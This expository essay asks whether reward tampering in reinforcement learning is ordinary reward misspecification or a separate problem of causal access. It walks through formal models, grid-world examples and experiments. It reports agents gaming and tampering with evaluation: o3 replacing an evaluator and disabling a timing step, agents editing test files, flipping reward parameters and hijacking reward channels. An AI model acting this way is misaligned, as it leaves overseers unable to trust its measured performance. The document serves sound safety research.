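# Is reward tampering just a misspecified reward?

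## What reward tampering is, and the claim in dispute

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent obtains reward without doing its task, by interfering with whatever measures its performance or computes its score. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Developers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models. An older name for tampering is wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats neglected food and sleep to keep pressing a button that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode.

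Researchers disagree about what kind of problem reward tampering is. Some see it as an ordinary mistake in specifying the reward. The designers wanted an outcome in the world but rewarded a signal instead, and the agent produced the signal. Critics reply that this view leaves out the agent's causal access, meaning its ability to affect the system that produces its reward, and that writing a better reward would not remove that ability.

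### From the world to the reward

The simplest formal version of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state *s*, and the agent takes an action *a*. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′, and a reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is its rule for choosing actions. Learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode. In chess, the states are board positions, the actions are moves, and the reward is zero until the game ends, then 1, 0 or −1. In an example from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a household robot might earn positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

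A small grid world from Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The grid contains one diamond, three rocks and a goal area, and the agent moves the objects around. The reward at time *t* is

R_t = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

If the agent delivers the diamond at step 5 of a 20-step episode and keeps the rocks out, it collects a reward of 1 at each step from 5 to 20, for a total of 16. If a rock sits beside the diamond the whole time, the agent collects nothing.

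The formula applies directly to the state, but a physical system needs equipment to count the diamonds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, points out that even an abstract reward such as a board-game score "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors". Suppose the grid is a warehouse floor with real stones on it. The world state is how things actually are on that floor, including in corners that no camera covers. A camera turns part of the world state into an image, which is the signal. A program, the implemented reward function, counts the diamonds and rocks in the image and subtracts. The computer stores the result in memory and passes it to the agent, and the number that arrives is the observed reward. The intended reward is the one that would score the outcome the designers want, here using a correct count of the actual stones.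 The reward process is everything from the camera to the agent, including any people who supply ratings.

Each link can fail. The agent might hold a picture of a diamond in front of the lens, so that the image no longer matches the floor. It might edit the program to reward rocks, or overwrite the stored number. If the designers trained the program on human ratings, the agent might influence the raters and so change the resulting program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the same targets: the feedback, the observation, the code and the machine register that holds the reward. The process can also fail without the agent interfering with any of these. If the program counts anything that glitters as a diamond, the agent can get reward by putting broken glass in the goal area.

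Why would an agent bother with any of this? Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof for one case. They write the intended reward as R*(s), a function of the true state, and the implemented reward as R̃(o), a function of the observation *o*. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Assume that one manipulating action is always available and always brings an observed reward of 1, whatever the world state, while honest work brings at most *r* per step on average, with *r* below 1. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Manipulating at every step is then worth

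1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is worth more by at least 1 − r, which is positive, so an agent that maximises observed reward manipulates in every state.

The proof applies to an optimal agent, while an agent in training still has to discover the manipulating action. The proof also relies mostly on the assumption that manipulation always yields the maximum reward. A reward function that withheld reward from a manipulating agent would break that assumption, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone could build one.

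### Gaming, function tampering and input tampering

In reward gaming, an agent gets unintended reward without altering the process that produces the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers. The teacher marks as usual, but the marks don't reflect what the student learned. In another of the paper's examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

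The impossible coding tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) are a software example. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so a correct program could not pass them all. An agent could still pass all five by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the answer the faulty test requires. The test file is unchanged and the tests run exactly as written, but the program that passes them violates the specification.

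An agent in the same experiment could also edit the test file, against its instructions. This is function tampering, in which the agent changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. The study counted both routes as cheating, which is reasonable for measuring whether models cheat, but the present dispute requires counting them separately. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), a benchmark for agents that build machine-learning models, comes closer to this by making evaluator tampering its own category.

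METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a more direct case of function tampering in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Given a programming-contest problem, OpenAI's o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always returned a perfect score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares gaming to a corporation that exploits loopholes in the law, and tampering to one that also tries to influence the legal process.

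Function tampering also includes two less obvious cases. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that finds a variable in memory matching its own reward and increases it directly. They list this with attacks on the reward function, although the formula itself may be unchanged. The second case is feedback tampering, which they treat separately. An agent might stop its user from correcting a faulty reward function, or manipulate the user into approving the wrong things. This belongs here because the resulting reward function differs from the one that honest feedback would have produced.

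In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but alters how the function's inputs relate to the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter mention virtual-reality headsets, which people build partly to fool their own brains into registering more interesting surroundings than the real ones. They also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. METR saw a software version when it asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model disabled a step that the time measurement depended on, and the program then seemed to run almost infinitely fast. The rule that faster is better had not changed, but the measured time no longer depended on the program's speed.

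The model was not learning from the scores in METR's tests, so those scores were not rewards. METR treats the behaviour as evidence that the model had learned to cheat for reward in training.

The line between gaming and input tampering is hard to draw exactly. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera reveals about the room, but nobody would call that tampering. Everitt and Hutter therefore require a change beyond the "intended range of variation", so their definition depends on what the designers intended. Checking whether the camera still works isn't enough, because a camera with a photograph taped in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it. The photograph changes the connection between the image and the features that matter for the task. Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering from gaming, yet they also describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming",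 since the misleading input makes the reward function give the wrong reward.

A well-known experiment falls in this gap. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human evaluator think it was grasping the object. Krakovna and colleagues discuss the case as a problem of inaccurate human feedback, and Africa and Ting use it as an example of reward hacking, which they contrast with wireheading. By the definition above, it looks more like input tampering, because the hand made the camera image misleading.

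To describe such connections precisely, researchers often draw a graph called a causal influence diagram. Its nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the quantities it maximises and other variables. Its arrows show what affects what and what the agent knows when it decides. If a path runs from an action through some part of the reward process to a reward, the agent can influence that part and may gain by doing so.

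### The claim in dispute

*Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the clearest case for treating all of this as one problem. Suppose the designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. A human watches the plate and presses a reward button when they see an apricot there. This works as long as providing a real apricot is the only effective way to get the button pressed. A more capable agent could make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, seize the button, alter the connection between the button and what the agent receives, or take over the whole reward channel. The article treats all four as reflecting "the same basic problem", which is that training has aimed the agent at a percept rather than at the apricot on the plate.

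A defender of this view can start from the general problem that designers want a certain state of the world but cannot feed that state into a computer. They instead reward a proxy, a signal that normally accompanies the outcome they want. A strong optimiser finds the cases where it can get the signal without the outcome, such as fake fruit or a seized button. On this view, treating the seized button as a different kind of failure sorts errors by where they occurred, even though in both cases the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

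Krakovna and colleagues reach a similar classification through different reasoning. They use "task specification" broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward. Designers commonly assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification. This is false in the real world, because "any task specification has a physical manifestation", such as a file on a computer or preferences in someone's head. An agent that tampers exploits this false assumption, so Krakovna and colleagues include tampering among the challenges of specification gaming. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise calls reward tampering a special case of reward hacking. This classification is common but not universal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but later turns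 out to be wrong, even if the designers specified the reward perfectly.

The classification claim is that every case of tampering is a case of misspecification. The remedy claim is that a better-specified reward would prevent tampering. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. A forged cheque and an arithmetical slip both leave an account with the wrong balance, but checking the sums catches only the slip. Africa and Ting take roughly this position, counting wireheading as a subset of reward hacking but saying that the solutions "differ fundamentally". In their view, ordinary reward hacking needs better specification, whereas wireheading needs a design in which agents cannot come to control their reward signals. Arbital does not make the simple remedy claim either. Its article concludes that rewards computed from an agent's direct inputs will fail for sufficiently advanced agents,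 and it explores ways to aim the agent at the cause behind the signal.

The classification claim sounds more plausible under some meanings of "misspecification" than others. In the narrow sense, a reward is misspecified if the reward function, working as designed, gives the wrong value to some outcome. The program that mistakes glass for diamonds is an example. In the wide sense, misspecification is any gap between observed and intended reward, whatever causes it.

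If the original warehouse program scores every arrangement of stones correctly and the agent changes its minus sign to a plus, the reward for having one diamond and one rock in the goal area rises from 0 to 2. This is wide misspecification, because the observed reward exceeds the intended reward by 2. It is much less clear that it is narrow misspecification, because the function the designers wrote would have returned the correct reward but was no longer running.

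The classification claim is true almost by definition in the wide sense, so it gives little guidance on what to fix. It would be much more useful in the narrow sense, because the natural repair for a function that gives wrong values is one that gives right values. Establishing the wide claim therefore doesn't justify the narrow repair. A defender of the remedy claim has to show that the designers could have written a reward function that assigned a low value to the act of tampering itself, and that this low value would still have reached the agent, or at least deterred it, once tampering was under way.

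The answer affects what developers should work on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that gaming problems are "in principle solvable by improving the reward model", the learned program that supplies the reward. Tampering bypasses or changes that program, so it may instead call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. If the remedy claim is right, there is no need to treat the two separately, and developers should put their effort into better formulas, better tests and more informative human ratings. If it is wrong, an agent with an excellent reward function could still have the means and the motive to get around it, and developers would have to focus on what the agent can reach and what it optimises. Everitt and Hutter put most of their hope in the objective, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most barriers.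 They also note that an agent with no incentive to tamper would still need a well-specified reward.

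## The case that tampering is ordinary misspecification

The view that tampering is ordinary misspecification is easiest to defend mathematically. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) built a single model of the ways an agent can observe an unintended reward: a bug in the scoring program, a short-circuited sensor, a deceived supervisor, or a hijacked reward channel. The model does not distinguish tampering from gaming, though Everitt and Hutter, who both worked on it, later drew that distinction.

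### One model for three failures

The model, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, starts from an ordinary decision process with states, actions and transition probabilities. Each state *s* has an intended reward R*(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C then takes a state and the intended reward there, and returns the number that the agent receives. The observed reward is therefore

R̂(s) = C_s(R*(s)).

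C_s returns its input unchanged when the reward process works properly and returns something else in a corrupt state. The agent typically knows neither R* nor C. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the amount of intended reward it misses compared with an agent that knew both from the start.

They apply the model to very different failures. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. If the designers cared about the race, the intended reward in the loop is 0, and C raises it to a high number. An imaginary house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and delivers the maximum reward, so in the shower C_s turns every intended reward into 1. An intelligent agent might also hijack its reward channel and give itself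 the maximum, in which case C departs from the intended reward in all the states where the agent controls the channel.

The boat is an example of reward gaming, and the hijacker is an example of reward tampering. The robot interferes with its own sensor, but only by standing in the wrong place. The model does not represent these differences. In it, all three agents have found states where R̂(s) is larger than R*(s).

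According to a footnote in the paper, one could instead define the model by two reward functions, R* and R̂, and leave the corruption function C implicit in the difference between them. The definitions are equivalent because each state has just one intended reward, so the model uses only one value of C_s. The formula gives R̂ from R* and C, and for any R* and R̂ there is a suitable C, since C_s can return R̂(s) whatever its input. The rewards in the model are therefore a list of states with two numbers for each, R*(s) and R̂(s). The list doesn't show how the second number came to differ from the first, and an ordinary misspecified reward produces the same kind of list.

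Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that an agent could improve by the proxy while doing worse by the true reward. Suppose the house robot can wash dishes, which earns 0.8 per step on both measures, or stand in the shower, which earns an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. The observed reward ranks the shower higher and the intended reward ranks the dishes higher, so the pair is hackable. The definition applies without any reference to the short circuit. Skalse and colleagues accordingly say that tampering can be viewed as a special case of reward hacking.

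Ignoring the cause can also be useful in practice. Everitt and colleagues tested a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold instead of heading for the highest. In one small grid, four tiles had an intended reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. Over a million steps, an ordinary learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged an intended reward below 0.01. The quantiliser averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, though results varied widely from run to run. These figures would be the same whether the corrupt tile represented a lagoon, a shower or a hijacked computer.

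### The reward machinery as part of the state

The model has a fixed R̂, but an agent that edits its reward function seems to change R̂. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function is always the same in the same state, and they leave open what happens if the agent's actions can alter it. A defender of the reduction can address this by including the reward process in the state. Let s = (w, m), where *w* describes the world outside the reward process and *m* describes the condition of the reward process: its code, stored parameters, sensors, wiring and raters. Apart from random noise, which can be averaged out, the reward the agent receives depends only on *w* and *m*, so R̂(w, m) is a single fixed function. An agent that rewrites the code of its reward function changes *m* and so moves to another state, much as it would by crossing the room.

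Everitt and Hutter's world of rocks and diamonds has a version that suits this construction well, although they designed it to show tampering as a distinct problem. Two reward parameters lie on the floor of the grid. With D diamonds and K rocks in the goal area, the observed reward is

R̂ = θ_D · D + θ_K · K,

where each θ is either 1 or −1. The agent flips a parameter by standing on it. The designers want θ_D = 1 and θ_K = −1, but the parameters start out the wrong way round, and a user corrects them if the agent pays a visit. Take a goal area that holds one diamond and two rocks:

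| Condition of the parameters | θ_D | θ_K | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mistake | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| After the user's correction | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After the agent's tampering | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A standard optimal agent sets both parameters to 1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. The initial setting is a mistake by the designers and the final one is function tampering, but the observed reward overvalues both states, by 2 and 4 respectively. Rescaling the rewards to fit between 0 and 1 would not change this. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can identify function tampering in a standard Markov decision process until someone declares that certain tiles count as the reward function.

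Skalse and colleagues go further, arguing that if the state captures the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of it, which makes the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise". In the grid, the designers would write a function that counts the stones, reads the parameters, and gives a low reward whenever the agent has moved a parameter. This is probably the most plausible version of the remedy claim.

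### Tampering and Goodhart's law

A less formal argument for the same classification relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people optimise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a "misspecification-amplifying effect". A gap between the measure and the goal may do little harm until someone optimises the measure hard.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong says that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards its goal, it manipulates "some narrow measurement channel" so that the channel no longer measures the goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. Armstrong gives the example of an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. He counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, takes over the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around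 each barometer and pumps in air. He is much less sure that filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would count. That would also be a failure of alignment, but the AI would be changing the world on the same scale as its intended goal.

Every case of wireheading is then a case of Goodhart's law, because the agent maximises a proxy in place of the intended objective. A school that teaches to the test also optimises a proxy, but it isn't wireheading, because the school drills students in facts and skills, which teachers would do anyway, and doesn't take control of the marking. Armstrong also classes the CoastRunners boat as a case of Goodhart's law but not wireheading, since going round and hitting targets is more or less what the agent was there to do. He thinks the same behaviour in a richer game, such as SimCity, would look more like wireheading.

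Armstrong also describes wireheading as a failure of abstraction, in which a broad goal has collapsed into the output of one channel. Krakovna and colleagues use the same phrase for a wider range of cases. In one, a simulated robot learning to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task's false assumptions about the simulator's physics rather than to the bug itself. The designers of a traffic system would make the same kind of error if they assumed that the routing software had no security holes. Designers rarely state such assumptions, including the assumption that an agent cannot tamper with its own reward, because the details never occur to them.

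On this view tampering lies at the far end of a range. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) calls it a "more troubling form of specification gaming", with flattery of users among the milder forms, and reports an experiment in which a model trained on milder forms occasionally went on to tamper. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the whole range into one equation. For a prompt *x* and a model's output *y*, they define the proxy gap as

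Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy. Long-windedness, flattery, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator are, in their account, just different strategies for exploiting Δ.

### Which kind of proxy failure?

However, Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and they do not all have the same fix. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

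The regressional variant arises whenever a measure equals the goal plus some noise. Choosing the options with the highest measurements then also selects for noise that happens to be positive. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that measures 4 points above the mean is expected to be only 2 points above the mean on the goal. A higher measurement still predicts a better outcome in this case, but the reading on an agent's reward counter no longer predicts the outcome once the agent has set it to the maximum.

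In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes a system into states where the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. The boat fits this well, since hitting targets goes with progress along the course in ordinary play but not in the lagoon. With the enlarged state, tampering looks extremal too. R̂ follows R* as long as *m* is intact, but once the agent has hijacked the channel, R̂ is 1 regardless of the world, and a search for high reward will tend to end up in those hijacked states.

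In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and two of its subtypes closely resemble the two forms of tampering. In metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. An agent that overwrites its stored reward does something similar. In intermediary intervention, someone sets a variable between the goal and the measure, such as the image from a camera that watches the goal area. Unlike the earlier variants, causal failure requires neither uncertainty nor a misunderstanding of the relationships. Designers may know exactly how stones, image and reward are connected, and the agent can still break the connection. Manheim and Garrabrant add that causal failures can also come from mistaken beliefs or lack of foresight, so a defender of the reduction could still blame the designers for not foreseeing the intervention.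 But the designers would then have failed to predict the agent's actions, and the reward function might still have scored every untampered outcome correctly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats tampering as adversarial rather than causal Goodhart, applying the adversarial label when a policy "actively manipulates the proxy". In its much milder causal example, a reward model learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and optimisation then produces length without quality. Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial" for cases in which a second party has goals of its own. One type is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Reinforcement learning has a similar structure, because designers set the incentive and an agent responds to it.

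The two labels are compatible, since "adversarial" concerns who breaks the link and "causal" concerns how. But neither label alone distinguishes tampering from gaming. The cobra breeders gamed the bounty by delivering real dead snakes, without interfering with the bounty office, yet Manheim and Garrabrant model their behaviour as metric manipulation through a cause the authorities had overlooked. Goodhart's law supports the claim that tampering is a proxy failure, but its variants don't separate altering a reward process from exploiting one.

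### From the classification to the remedy

In the comments on Armstrong's essay, one reader asked what purpose the distinction between wireheading and other reward hacking served, given that both have the same cure, a reward function that matches the real goals. Another replied that the cures might differ. The arguments so far show that tampering is misspecification in the wide sense, but that alone doesn't show that the distinction serves no purpose.

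The corruption function combines two steps that designers control to very different degrees. Let W(s) be the reward that the function, as written, gives in state *s*, and let D_s be whatever happens to that number on its way to the agent. Then R̂(s) = D_s(W(s)). In the lagoon, suppose W gives 1 where the intended reward is 0, and D passes the number on unchanged. The designers can rewrite W to give 0 for circling, and the agent will receive 0. In the shower, suppose W correctly gives 0, but the short circuit turns every number into 1. However the designers rewrite W, the agent will still receive 1. Both states have an intended reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1, so they look identical in the model, but better specification fixes only the lagoon.

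Everitt and colleagues note that someone who knew the exact relation between observed and true reward could define a non-corrupt reward function. But in the shower example, that function's output would still pass through the same wet sensor.

The proposal from Skalse and colleagues has a similar difficulty. Including the effects of tampering in the state is a choice of notation, but physical equipment has to detect those effects and deliver a low reward to the agent, and the agent may already have altered that equipment. An agent that can move the parameters in the grid might also be able to delete the rule against moving them. The designers could instead penalise the steps that lead up to tampering, while the equipment still works. That may work in some systems, but it has to be shown for each one and doesn't follow from the fact that tampered states are overvalued.

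The enlarged function R̂(w, m) describes everything the equipment would do in any condition, including after the agent has taken it apart. Nobody wrote that function, and developers cannot correct it just by editing a formula. This counts against calling it the real reward function, which a defender might do to argue that tampering is misspecification in the narrow sense too.

Several researchers who group these failures together still treat the remedies separately. Krakovna and colleagues list avoiding tampering as a separate challenge from capturing the task in a reward function and avoiding mistaken assumptions. Dharna and colleagues say that a flawed reward generally needs replacing, while an agent that escapes a loosely constrained environment usually calls for bug fixes or tighter constraints. They consider the boundary fuzzy, though, because rewards and constraints jointly define the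 task. Anthropic compares tampering to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. An employer who discovered this would secure the payroll system and have little reason to rewrite the contract's salary clause.

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to compression. Evaluators reduce many human concerns to a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. This explains padding and flattery well, but it explains a rewritten test file less well, because an agent with access to the file could replace a very detailed set of tests as easily as a crude one. Wang and colleagues themselves put such cases in a separate "environment-level" class, in which the agent alters the medium through which it is overseen.

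Even the quantiliser, which does work without regard to the cause, loses much of its guarantee once the state includes the reward machinery. Under favourable assumptions, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a fraction *f* of states is corrupt, its long-run average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √f)².

For f = 0.001, the bound is about 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Splitting every state into two versions, one with the reward channel intact and one with it hijacked, makes at least half of the states corrupt and raises the bound to about 0.91 or more. Everitt and colleagues suggest that hijacking may be comparatively rare among the strategies open to an agent, since overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. That would improve the odds of avoiding it. How rare it is depends on how easily the agent can reach the channel, which the two columns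 of rewards do not show.

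## The case that tampering is a separate problem of causal access

Researchers who treat tampering as a separate problem start from the agent's access to the equipment that produces its rewards. Some of them had helped merge tampering with gaming in 2017 but changed their position soon afterwards.

### From one category to two

The paper on the corrupted-reward model was one of two from 2017 that put both problems under a single heading. The other, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, introduced a set of small test environments and listed two of them under reward gaming. In a boat race, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and it can earn just as many by stepping back and forth on one tile as by going around the track. In a garden, the agent earns points for every tomato that looks watered, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The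 agent can avoid watering them by putting a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered.

Tom Everitt worked on both papers and on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which separated the categories a year later because they seemed to need different fixes. In its example of gaming, researchers trained a reward model on Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising while the agent's real game score fell sharply. Users who keep giving feedback during training can correct a reward model as the agent finds its weak points.

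The paper's example of tampering is a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. An agent could in theory use it to raise its own score, and a more accurate measure of good play would not prevent this. The paper concedes that such examples are "somewhat contrived" and that good software design might prevent the problem in practice. But better software design doesn't improve the reward, so this is consistent with the claim that tampering and misspecification need different work.

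Everitt and Hutter treated misspecification and tampering as separate categories in 2019, and their elevator example shows how designers normally fix specification errors. If the reward is minus the passengers' total waiting time, the elevator picks people up quickly and never drops them off. Adding transport time to the formula fixes that, but the elevator then ignores the higher floors at busy times. Squaring the times penalizes very long waits more heavily, and the elevator then behaves sensibly. Each edit works because the elevator cannot change the formula.

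*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments on AI models, still treats specification gaming and reward tampering as related but distinct.

### Accurate feedback and secure feedback

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, trace the difference between gaming and tampering to two assumptions that standard reinforcement learning makes about feedback. The first is that feedback is accurate, meaning that what the designers supply reflects what they want. The second is that it is secure, meaning that it reaches the agent unaltered. Gaming problems arise when feedback is inaccurate, and tampering problems when it is insecure.

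The two assumptions are easy to run together because a reward usually does two jobs. It defines the task, and it teaches the agent. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one function R does both. Kumar and colleagues separate them. In their model, a true reward function defines the task, and the researchers use it only to evaluate the agent. The designers choose what feedback to supply, and a corruption function then turns the supplied feedback D into the feedback the agent observes. Leaving out a term for questions that the agent may ask, this is

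D̃ = c(s′, D),

where s′ is the state that follows the agent's latest action. An action can therefore affect the feedback that the agent receives about that same action.

When the feedback is a reward, the total error splits into two parts:

observed − intended = (observed − supplied) + (supplied − intended).

The first bracket is zero if the feedback is secure, and the second is zero if the feedback is accurate. As with the robot in the shower, better specification directly affects only the second bracket.

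### A correct reward function that the agent can alter

Everitt and Hutter's grid with alterable settings shows both errors. In the published version, the designers get the initial settings wrong, and the optimal standard agent sets both to 1 and collects everything. The designers' mistake makes this version a slightly awkward example for the view that tampering is a separate problem. If the agent flips the diamond setting before the user has corrected anything, it even changes that setting to the value the designers wanted.

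In the August 2019 version, the settings initially match what the user wants, with diamonds worth 1 and rocks worth −1. Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks to collect. An agent that delivers only the diamond earns 1 per step. If it first changes the rock setting to 1 and then delivers all three stones, it earns 1 + 2 = 3 per step. Under the original settings, the same three stones would have earned 1 − 2 = −1.

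Altering the setting takes time, but not enough to deter the agent. In a 20-step episode, an honest agent that delivers the diamond at step 5 collects 16. A tampering agent that has everything in place by step 12 collects 3 at each of the remaining nine steps, or 27, even if it earned nothing before then. Finishing as late as step 15 would still earn it 18. Longer episodes favour tampering more, because the agent makes the detour only once but collects the extra 2 at every step afterwards.

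The two kinds of error can now be measured separately. In every row below, the goal area holds the diamond and both rocks, and the supplied reward is the one the designers' own settings would give.

| Case | Intended | Supplied | Observed | Error from inaccuracy | Error from insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings, left alone | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Right settings, agent alters the rock setting | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
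| Wrong settings, agent alters the diamond setting | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The corrupted-reward model records only the totals 2, 4 and 4. It therefore represents the last two cases identically, even though the designers made a bad mistake about stones in one and no mistake about them in the other. Kumar and colleagues argue that altering a reward function is no different from altering its output at every step, provided the agent receives the same numbers either way. This is their reply to the possible objection that the agent altered the function rather than the message, so nothing interfered with the delivery.

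Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, ran an experiment on a similar grid. Words on the floor specified the reward, and the agent could push them around, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You. At first the words specified a reward for diamonds, which the user wanted, but the grid contained more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks instead. It earned more reward than an agent designed to judge its plans by the current reward function, but did much worse at collecting diamonds, so comparing the two by reward alone would have favored the wrong agent.

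Someone who thinks tampering is just a misspecified reward would add a penalty for changing the settings. But in doing so they concede that the agent's access to the settings created the problem, because the original reward function needs no such penalty in a grid where the agent can't reach them.

### The path through the parameter

A causal influence diagram makes that access explicit. Everitt and Hutter divide the full state into two parts. S_t covers the stones and the agent's position at time *t*, and Θ_t covers the reward parameters. The reward at time *t* is R(S_t; Θ_t), so both parts have arrows leading to it. The agent's first action, A₁, can then affect the next reward by two routes:

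A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

In the upper route, the agent moves a stone and the reward function counts it, without tampering. In the lower route, the agent steps onto the tile that holds the rock setting, which flips the setting from −1 to 1. The reward function then uses the new setting, so two rocks that would have subtracted 2 from the reward add 2 instead. The setting stays flipped, so the agent's step also affects R₃, through Θ₃, and later rewards.

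Everitt and Hutter find incentives to control a variable by looking for variables on a path from action to reward. They make an exception for variables that matter only because they inform the agent's later actions, because the agent then wants accurate information and has no reason to control the variable.

The diagram suggests two repairs. One is to build a wall around the parameter tiles, which would remove the arrow from A₁ to Θ₂, and with it the incentive to tamper, without changing the value of any arrangement of stones. The other is to revise those values and leave the arrow in place, but the agent would then usually still have something to gain from changing the parameters. Everitt and Hutter mention one exception, a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, but this would also leave the agent with no reason to collect diamonds.

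The rule identifies only an incentive, though Everitt and Hutter intend it as a guide to what agents will do as they become more capable. A particular agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, its data and chance. The rule also does not distinguish S₂ (the stones) from Θ₂ (the parameters), because both lie on a path from action to reward. Everitt and Hutter call only the lower route tampering because the user cares about the stones and rarely cares directly about the parameters, and the graph does not show what the user cares about.

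### An experiment with movable blocks

DeepMind researchers built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to see whether agents act on such incentives. The agent steers an avatar and collects apples. REALab has no protected channel for rewards. To send a reward, the system sets the distance between two blocks in the world, and the agent reads the reward from that distance. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks.

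If the base block is at position 0, the system sends a reward of 1 by placing the other block, the offset block, at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 21, it reads a reward of 21, but the system puts that block back at the next step. If the agent instead moves the base block to −20, every later reward it reads is 20 too high, because the system keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. The researchers chose this design so that the agent could cause both brief and lasting corruption.

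In a task called Unlock Door, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first, then the large one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent on this task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, and Kumar and colleagues describe how three of them behaved.

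At each step, a standard agent received the true reward through the blocks. It went to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. Moving a block changed the observed reward by far more than any apple could.

An imitation learner received a demonstrator's recommended actions through the blocks and learned to copy them. It gathered apples and left the blocks alone, though it scored somewhat worse than the demonstrator. In theory, it could have jammed the blocks in one position, making the demonstrator trivially easy to copy, but the researchers did not see this. The result needs some caution because Uesato and colleagues report that imitation performed significantly worse when demonstrations came through the blocks, which they attribute largely to how they built the blocks. Their good results for imitation come from agents that received demonstrations over a protected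 channel.

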